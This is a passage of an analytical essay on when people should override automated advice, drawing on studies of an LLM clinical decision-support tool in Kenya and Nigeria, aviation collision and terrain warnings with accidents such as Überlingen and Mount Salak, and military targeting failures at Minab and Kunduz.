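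As part of the coaching, Penda showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues'. The comparison probably made inattentive clinicians read the alerts. It could also push clinicians to follow an alert they had good reason to ignore.

AI Consult offers a way to test whether missing information caused a disagreement. When a clinician adds a fact to her notes, the model checks the record again. If the alert then turns from red to green and her plan hasn't changed, the new fact explains the disagreement. If she changes the prescription instead, she has accepted the advice. Both cases count as resolved in the left-in-red rate, but Penda could tell them apart because it can view the model's inputs, its responses and the final notes.

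The clinicians' survey answers suggest that giving the model more facts doesn't always help. One complained that the model gave a red alert for injected drugs even after the notes said that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The model had already received that fact, so the disagreement was about how to weigh it. Others wanted the model to account for Kenyan guidelines and the drugs available to local clinics. A developer can add that information once to cover all patients, as Penda had already begun to do in the model's instructions.

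In other cases, the model never received the relevant fact, so a stronger model would have had the same problem. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. In three, reviewers concluded that AI Consult could not have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before treatment was complete.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial in which a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 91.8 percent of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions justified.

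Even if all 232 outright rejections were unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed some or all of the advice. The result therefore doesn't prove that clinicians reject good advice for bad reasons. Agweyu and colleagues report how often clinicians departed from the advice, but not why. The panel members hadn't met the patients, so they faced the same difficulty as the pharmacists in Riyadh.

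In the same trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored AI Consult, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a modest benefit.

### Reviewers who had met the patient

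*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reviewer's judgment of AI advice can depend on whether the reviewer has seen the patient. In the study, 21 community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, examined 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

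For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records. They found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the originals. The physicians who had met the same 59 patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended than the physicians who had met them did.

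The treating physicians may have learned something from these patients that made them doubt the treatment would work. But the academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. So this disagreement, too, could come from either outside information or judgment. Korom and colleagues' main result was that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The disagreement is a reason for caution about that result, because the physicians who counted those errors had only the visit records.

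Abaluck and colleagues also tested how well the health workers chose which advice to reject. They used another language model, GPT-5, to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the treating physician's. Workers followed 37 percent of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer and 34 percent of those that would have moved it further away. Any outside information they had about their patients barely helped them tell good advice from bad.

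To test whether missing information had caused the bad advice, the researchers asked the model for new comments on nearly all of the cases, keeping each worker's plan but replacing the worker's description of the patient with the physician's. The model's advice on laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its advice on prescriptions didn't change significantly.

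Overall, the model still made about 1.25 recommendations per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, down from 1.32. Missing observations explained only a small part of the disagreement. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell whether the physicians had left some of what they knew out of their notes or the model had interpreted the same facts differently.

In surveys after each patient, the health workers reported an error in the model's advice in only 0.5 percent of visits, yet 10 of the 18 who answered the question at the end of the study agreed that the advice had contained errors. Workers had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which Abaluck and colleagues suggest may have kept reports low. The workers ignored about two-thirds of the model's recommendations, so they probably disagreed with it much more often than they reported.

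## Aviation: what a pilot must see before disregarding a warning

A pilot who gets a collision warning has about five seconds to start maneuvering, too little time to type a reason for disregarding it, as a doctor can with hospital software. Aviation regulators therefore decide in advance which observations justify disregarding a warning, and investigators work out afterwards why a crew disregarded one. The main rules concern two systems: the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, also called ACAS), which warns of other aircraft, and the Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS), which warns of ground and obstacles.

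### What the two systems receive

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing and altitude. It operates independently of equipment on the ground, according to the European Union's legal definition (EUR-Lex, 2025). TCAS usually issues a traffic advisory first, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their RAs so that the crews don't maneuver in the same direction.

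TCAS does not track an aircraft without a working transponder, according to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines. An aircraft that doesn't report its altitude never triggers an RA, however close it comes. One that reports a wrong altitude can trigger an unnecessary RA or fail to trigger a necessary one. TCAS also has no access to controllers' instructions, the crews' intentions or the view from the cockpit.

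TCAS has no data on pilots' intentions, which causes many unwanted resolution advisories. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and its crew will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Both crews may know this, but TCAS detects only the rapid climb, which would soon take the airliner through the other aircraft's altitude if it continued. The FAA advises pilots to reduce their vertical speed to less than 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet before leveling off, which makes their intention detectable from the data TCAS already receives.

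TAWS has two parts. The basic part uses the altimeters, the landing-guidance signal, and flap and landing gear positions to detect, for example, a descent that is too fast. The forward-looking part compares the aircraft's position with a stored database of terrain, obstacles and airports. *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.290 Ground proximity detection*, training guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, lists facts that can be missing or wrong. If the database lacks the airfield where the crew intends to land, TAWS can issue alerts on a good approach. An inaccurate position can produce a false alert or suppress a real one. Pilots can supply some facts beforehand. For example, a crew that plans to land with an unusual flap setting can switch off the flap input.

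### When a crew may disregard a warning

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of research by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, ICAO documents state that pilots should follow every RA unless the aircraft's safety is at risk. The European rule, which the UK has kept as the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, has the same single exception. Pilots must follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instructions, and must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the RA.

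In Europe, pilots may not disregard a resolution advisory (RA) because they can see the other aircraft, even in perfect weather. *ACAS II* (2020), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks manufacturers to remove any text from their manuals that lets pilots do so. The aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the RA.

In the United States, the FAA lets pilots disregard a resolution advisory (RA) if they can ensure separation through "definitive visual acquisition" of the other aircraft. They must have no doubt that this aircraft triggered the RA and that it is not a collision hazard, and nothing else may complicate the situation. The FAA also warns that pilots can misjudge what they see. At cruising altitude it is hard to tell whether another aircraft is higher or lower, and a heavy aircraft flying slowly with its nose up may look as if it is climbing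 when it is level. The other crew may also be about to maneuver in response to its own RA.

For terrain, the CAA guidance tells pilots never to ignore a warning. They must climb at once, and keep climbing until they can see that the aircraft will clear the terrain or until they are above the safe altitude for the area, even if the warning stops. The only exception is by day, in clear visual conditions, when it is immediately clear that the aircraft is in no danger. The crew must then respond as it would to a caution, the milder kind of alert, by correcting whatever caused it. Many airlines are stricter. According to *GPWS*, an article on ground proximity warnings, their procedures typically let a pilot who can see the terrain in daylight ignore an alert but not a warning. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2025) left the European version of the guidance on warnings unchanged and added training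 for the surprise of an unexpected warning.

These rules still leave some judgment to pilots, who must decide whether following an RA would endanger the aircraft. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also keeps the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. But the rules exclude most of the reasons a pilot might give for disregarding a warning. A pilot may not disregard an RA because of a controller's instruction, or a terrain warning because of a suspicion that the database is wrong.

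#### Why a suspicion is not enough

In one review of airline data, false and unnecessary terrain warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones. On those figures, any given warning is probably wrong, but a pilot should still climb in response to it.

As in the Petrov case, the right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If one warning in eight is genuine, the crew should climb when a crash is more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary climb. If a crash is a million times as bad, the crew should continue only if the odds that the warning is genuine are below 1 to 1,000,000. Those odds start at 1 to 7, so the crew needs evidence with a likelihood ratio below 0.000007 to justify continuing. A clear view of the ground in daylight could be that strong, but a hunch about the database could not.

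Designers have built some exceptions into TCAS. It issues no RAs below 1,000 feet above the ground and no "descend" RAs below 1,100, and it stops issuing RAs during a TAWS "pull up" warning. A pilot who rejects a "descend" RA at 1,500 feet only because the ground is close may therefore be allowing for a risk that the design already covers. High ground ahead is different because TCAS has no terrain map, and the FAA warns that an RA may conflict with the climb needed to clear the terrain.

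### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the 757. All 71 died, according to the official report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

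Both aircraft had working TCAS. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions in this order, according to an account for FlightGlobal by David Learmount and the recorded timeline:

1. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so.
2. About seven seconds after the controller's call, TCAS issued a "climb" RA to the Tupolev. The 757's crew received a "descend" RA and followed it.
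3. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member said, "It says climb", and another replied, "He is guiding us down."
4. Seven seconds after the RA, the controller repeated the instruction to descend.
5. TCAS issued an "increase climb" RA to the Tupolev eight seconds before the aircraft collided.

The controller's instruction was outside information, because TCAS had no way to receive it. If both TCAS units had received it, they might have sent the Tupolev down and the 757 up. The cockpit conversation also suggests that the crew would have climbed if the controller had said nothing. Both points suggest an information override, and the information was accurate, since the controller did want the Tupolev to descend.

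The Tupolev's crew didn't know that TCAS had instructed the 757 to descend. Neither did the controller, because TCAS does not automatically transmit RAs to controllers. The 757's crew radioed that they were making a "TCAS descent" only 13 seconds before the collision, according to times given by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives (BAAA). The controller's instruction to the Tupolev would have been sensible without TCAS, but it made the Tupolev descend too.

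A crew that ignores an RA can also weaken the other aircraft's protection. The CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that coordination restricts the RAs available to the other aircraft, whose TCAS then works less well than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had no clear international rule on this. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found ICAO's procedures for responding to RAs ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The BFU also criticized the Swiss air traffic service's controller training and safety management.

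The rule is now explicit, but crews don't always follow it. In June 2011, over Switzerland, the crew of a small Hahn Air jet obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. They passed an Airbus with 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Both pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and *TCAS RA Survey* reports that investigators could not explain why they followed the controller instead of TCAS.

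### Two terrain warnings: Smolensk and Mount Salak

On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tu-154M carrying President Lech Kaczyński hit trees and crashed short of the runway at Smolensk North, a military airfield in Russia. All 96 people on board died. The crew had continued to descend in thick fog despite repeated TAWS warnings, including "pull up". The airfield was missing from the TAWS database.

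A crew that knew this would expect a warning on any approach to that runway, safe or not. The warning would not change the probability of danger, so it would give them no reason to think the approach was safe. In fog, at an airfield without precise landing guidance, the danger was high before any warning sounded.

The crew also had misleading height readings. The navigator was reading heights from the radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below. The approach crossed a valley, so the readings overstated the aircraft's height above the runway. If the airfield had been in the database, the early alerts might not have sounded, but TAWS would probably still have warned the crew near the end because the aircraft was far below a normal approach path. The missing airfield could explain why the crew distrusted TAWS, but it did not make the last warnings wrong.

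Two years later, on 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. According to the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (NTSC), the crew had asked to fly a circle at 6,000 feet. A long conversation unrelated to the flight distracted them, and they did not notice the aircraft leave the circle.

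TAWS issued a "terrain ahead, pull up" warning about 38 seconds before impact and then six "avoid terrain" warnings. The captain switched the warnings off. According to *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012*, the official report says he assumed they came from a database problem. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found the crew might have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after the first warning.

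Like the doctor who counted kidney disease twice, the captain wrongly assumed that the system's information had a gap. Databases do contain errors, but he had seen nothing to suggest that this one did. Lacagnina (2013), in *Circle of Confusion*, notes that the crew was unfamiliar with the nearby mountains, so they could not reliably check the system against their own knowledge of the area. The investigators also cited the lack of a minimum-altitude warning on the controllers' radar. Such a warning could have given the crew an independent source.

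The database had a gap at Smolensk, while the suspected gap at Mount Salak did not exist. The daylight rule would have required both crews to climb regardless, because neither could see that the aircraft was safe. A pilot who follows the rule doesn't have to work out whether the database is wrong before climbing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crews in the two 737 MAX accidents had good evidence that an automatic system was wrong, and they tried to act on that evidence. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

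Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did so when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The 737 MAX had one such sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor it used gave a falsely high reading. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees.

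The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could activate again five seconds after they released them if the false reading continued. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew cut off electrical power to the stabilizer, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash, but at high speed they could not move the stabilizer enough by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

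These were information overrides. The pilots had instruments on the other side of the cockpit that disagreed with the captain's, and they could tell that the nose was dropping, but MCAS received none of this information. The second sensor's reading would have changed what MCAS did, and Boeing later redesigned the software to compare the two sensors and stay off when they disagree.

The crews lacked an explanation. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first accident, so the Lion Air crew had strong evidence that something was wrong but little to help them identify it. A rule about which observations count would not have saved them, because the software kept activating despite their repeated corrections.

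### How often pilots follow TCAS

Radar stations can record the resolution advisories (RAs) that aircraft transmit, so analysts can compare each one with what the aircraft did next. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, did this for MIT Lincoln Laboratory with US data. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, did it for EUROCONTROL with 12 months of data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarizes the European results. In an earlier survey, EUROCONTROL asked pilots what they had done.

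| Source | Sample | What counts as following the RA | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Londner and Moss | 80,955 US "climb" and "descend" RAs, 2008–2016 | At least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56 percent |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | 1,176 European RAs | The required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 38 percent |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | The same RAs | Enough change by 8 seconds, allowing for reaction time and acceleration | 55 percent |
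| *TCAS RA Survey* | 3,800 pilots in 90 countries, five years to 2017 | The pilot's own account | About 89 percent |

Method A can misclassify pilots who respond correctly. TCAS is designed for a pilot who takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when its crew gets a "climb" RA, a pilot who responds this way will still be descending at about 50 feet a minute after eight seconds. Method A can record that as a response in the opposite direction. At eight seconds, it recorded opposite responses to 34 percent of RAs, compared with 1 percent for Method B. By 12 seconds, the two methods gave similar figures for the share of RAs followed, at 55 and 54 percent.

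The American measure can overstate compliance. If a crew is already descending at 700 feet a minute when it gets a "descend" RA, it counts as compliant even if it does nothing. Londner and Moss found 99.98 percent compliance among such crews on approaches to parallel runways. Only 7 percent of crews on these approaches complied when an RA told them to reverse direction, which nearly always meant climbing. Climbing would usually have meant abandoning the landing, and pilots often had the aircraft on the other approach in sight. Overall, crews followed 45 percent of RAs on parallel approaches and 62 percent elsewhere.

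The American radar data include neither visual contact nor conversations with controllers, and the European study did not examine reasons, so neither shows why pilots did not comply. The survey did cover reasons, and of the RAs that pilots said they had not followed, 45 percent involved a decision based on seeing or avoiding the other aircraft. Another 15 percent ended before the pilot could respond, and 11 percent occurred close to the ground. EUROCONTROL judged that pilots might have had a legitimate reason in about 38 percent of the cases, but it did not accept visual contact as one.

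The survey's estimate that pilots fail to follow 11 percent of resolution advisories is far lower than the rate the radar studies suggest. Pilots who answer a voluntary survey may be unusually careful, and they may not notice or remember a response that was too weak. The survey and the radar studies also define noncompliance differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many pilots concealed noncompliance.

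Many pilots who relied on their eyes probably had good information. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of US RAs occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, a standard distance between some kinds of traffic. They caution that ignoring an RA does not necessarily compromise safety. But in the European data, aircraft passed at greater vertical distances when crews followed their RAs correctly than when they didn't.

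A case from November 2011 shows the risk to the other crew. A Finnair Boeing 757 was descending in clear daylight when its crew got a "climb" RA and continued down. They reported keeping the other aircraft, a Thomas Cook 757, in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS then had to instruct them to climb. The Finnair crew could not tell from watching the other aircraft what its TCAS would do next. The European rule prevents pilots from relying on such a view in the many cases where it is good enough, in order to avoid the few where it isn't. The American rule is meant to allow the former while still preventing the latter.

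### Piecing together what the crew knew

Accident investigators rarely rely on one record. A flight data recorder stores the aircraft's movements and control positions, and a voice recorder stores cockpit conversation and alarms. At Überlingen, flight data alone would have shown a Tupolev descending after a "climb" RA. The crew could have missed the RA, misunderstood it or rejected it. The voice recording shows that they heard it and discussed the controller's instruction.

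On the 757, the voice recorder captured the copilot telling the captain to "descend hard" two seconds before the collision, according to BAAA. At about the same moment, someone pushed the control column fully forward, which could not have been established from the voice recording alone. Even together, the recordings miss anything a pilot saw or thought but didn't mention. Many voice recorders also keep only the last two hours, so after a flight that lands safely, the relevant conversation may be gone before anyone asks for it.

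For ordinary flights, airlines can use routine flight data to check whether pilots followed collision avoidance advisories. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives guidance on this in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*. The data show deviations even by pilots who would never report themselves, but not the pilots' reasons.

Pilots' reports can explain why they disregarded a warning. In the United States, crews can describe an event to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System or to a similar program at their airline. The FAA promises not to begin enforcement action solely because of a TCAS event, provided the crew was trained, had its equipment on and had been following its clearance beforehand. That protection matters because the guidance lists fear of later scrutiny as a reason pilots hesitate to follow an RA.

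Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose when to file them. EUROCONTROL's voluntary reporting scheme received reports from 151 airlines in 2011, but some airlines reported only when they wanted feedback. The scheme also collected resolution advisories (RAs) automatically from air traffic services. Researchers can count RAs from automatic records and use the voluntary reports to explain some of them.

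The CAA guidance on terrain warnings asks for a written report whenever a crew changes its flight path in response to an alert, believes an alert was false, or thinks TAWS should have issued one and didn't. Analysts then sort the alerts into three groups:

- A false alert could not have been justified by the aircraft's position, and probably came from faulty equipment or data.
- A nuisance alert was appropriate, but the crew could tell by independent means that the flight path was safe.
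- A genuine alert was both appropriate and necessary.

A nuisance alert is one that the crew could answer with outside information. A false alert means that the equipment or the database needs repair. Under the guidance, pilots should not try to classify an alert while it is sounding.

Reports help only if they include what the crew did and why. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew stopped MCAS by cutting off electrical power to the stabilizer, then landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning that had shaken his control column for most of the flight, or that the crew had used the cutoff switches to stop the nose from dropping.

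## Military targeting: information that never reached the target database

The Lion Air captain left the cutoff switches out of his log entry, so the next crew lacked information it needed. Military targeting also depends on written records. Planners rarely see the building they propose to strike, so they rely on what other people wrote about it, sometimes years earlier.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to Just Security, news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target data.

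When O'Connor's article appeared in Newsweek on 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Satellite images and videos are public, but most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame another office or the software.

### How a building becomes a target

The base beside the school was probably a deliberate target, the military's term for one it selects in advance. Several news reports describe parts of the process for such targets, which runs roughly as follows.

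1. Analysts designate a building as a possible target. A former senior defense official, cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists do this years in advance, with layers of oversight. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency typically produce the targets.
2. The entry goes into a target database. The official one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.
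3. The regional command keeps its own target list, which military lawyers scrutinize. For Iran, this is US Central Command. Staff also compare proposed targets with a no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools.
4. Analysts can vet the intelligence behind an entry, but this step is optional.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units, as Defense One (2026) describes.
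6. Reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Commanders decide what to hit.

The former defense official said that an entry may go unreviewed from its creation until someone considers a strike. Later checks catch an outdated entry only if they use fresh evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing that a site has changed. If they look at separate evidence, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the second and third only read what the first one wrote, the chance stays at 20 percent.

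Military staff now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence and command functions. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

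Maven shortens some of the steps above. Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, though Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

AI may not have picked the site in Minab. Semafor reports that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time. Maven could still have affected how quickly the old entry became an order to strike.

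### What people knew about the site in Minab

The intended target was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the base and the school building in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In images from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the schoolyard, according to Yuan (2026), who summarized a CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

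The Los Angeles Times reported that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. One of CNN's sources gave a similar account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

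In the cases from medicine and aviation, the person with outside information usually made the decision. Here, an analyst had the information but, as far as is known, had no part in the decision. The approvers had never seen the analyst's note, so they couldn't use it to override the target entry. Military experts told Semafor that the building would have come off the target list if the entry had identified it as a school. The missing fact would therefore have changed the recommendation, and the obvious fix is to connect the two systems.

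The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence first appeared in satellite images. If the report is right, the planners' own imagery may have shown the fence and the separate entrance. A fence is a reason to look again, though it doesn't prove that a building is a school. The mistake would then be partly one of judgment, because staff failed to recognize or follow up on evidence they already had, and linking the databases would fix only part of the problem.

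Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and intelligence a targeter first receives are "just the start". He told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, and that work on updating it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to preventing civilian harm. Bryant's account suggests that checking targets against the list was a weak safeguard, but it doesn't establish whether the Minab school was on the list.

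### The warning that commanders bypassed

According to a summary by Common Dreams, CNN's sources describe a second failure, in which targets went onto a strike list even though senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind them was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

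Both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to Yuan. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts had too little time to update every entry. The analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began, some by ten years.

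If this is accurate, commanders overrode a correct warning. Nothing in the reports suggests they had outside information that the entries were current. They may have agreed that the targets needed checking but felt they had no time, which Singh and colleagues would class as a workflow override. Or they may have thought the old entries were reliable enough to use, which would be a judgment override. The word "expediency" fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second.

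The warning was also much less specific than the analyst's note, because it applied to a large number of entries and indicated only that they were old. Suppose that one in every 100 old entries now describes a civilian site. A commander can be 99 percent confident that any single entry is still a military target. If he approves 200 of them without checking, he should expect to hit two civilian sites, and he cannot tell from the warning which entries those are.

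Instead of checking every target before the war began, commanders could have postponed strikes on the ones they hadn't checked. A base that has stood in the same place for over a decade will probably still be there a week later. Commanders might reply that the people and equipment inside would have moved once the bombing started, and that surprise was worth some risk. That would be an argument about how much danger to civilians is acceptable, which new data can't settle.

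It is not clear whether Central Command used the optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

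### Human error or overreliance on Maven

Officials and experts disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed humans rather than AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

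*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg investigation that gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline is stronger than these findings because it names only AI.

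Both accounts can be correct, because one explains where the error came from and the other explains why nobody caught it. The database entry would have been just as outdated without Maven. But the faster staff can prepare targets, the more checking they have to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites White House figures showing that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. If checking one target took an analyst two hours, a command would need 57 analysts working 12-hour shifts every day. At 50 targets a day, it would need nine.

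Software can therefore make errors more likely to go unnoticed, even if it misidentifies nothing itself. Defense One similarly concludes from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps. Defenders of the system could answer that commanders could have used the time Maven saved to check targets, but chose to carry out more strikes. Maven's records might show which explanation is better, if they include what the screen displayed about the site, who opened the entry, and how long they looked at it before approving the strike.

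In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military began using AI, but this doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### What the military changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Experts had told the Los Angeles Times that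 a similar check could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and have a person review any mismatch.

These changes address both failures at Minab. Public information could reveal a school even if an analyst's note stayed in a separate tool. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so people who use them without Maven can still encounter an error it has flagged. The new flags also help only if commanders are willing to wait for an answer, and CNN's sources say they were not in February.

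### Kunduz, 2015

Two older cases have official accounts. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was supposed to hit the local headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, a nearby building that the Taliban had captured. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November, and Central Command published a redacted investigation report in April 2016.

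The gunship had taken off early for an emergency, without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. It then moved several miles from its usual orbit because the crew believed someone had fired a missile at it. At that distance its targeting system was less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates for the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 meters away.

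The crew were right to doubt the system, because they could see it was pointing to an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the Afghan forces' description, relayed by an American commander on the ground, and settled on the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the system correctly pointed to the headquarters, but the crew stayed with the hospital.

The crew based their override on information the targeting system lacked, since it had received coordinates but no description of the building. The realigned coordinates pointed to only one building, while the description roughly matched both the hospital and the headquarters. The description's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so it gave the crew little reason to prefer either one.

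The crew's reason for distrusting the system was also out of date. The aircraft's distance had caused the error, which disappeared when the aircraft returned. A person who overrides a system because of a fault needs to check whether the fault remains once the conditions that caused it have changed. At Kunduz, the crew could have asked the ground commander for a detail that distinguished the two buildings.

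About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates of the building they were about to hit to their headquarters at Bagram, which gave staff there one more chance to prevent the strike. The staff had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but they didn't notice the match. Unlike the analyst's note about Minab, the decisive information was available to them. Software that automatically compared each new set of coordinates with the list could have caught the match, provided the list was current.

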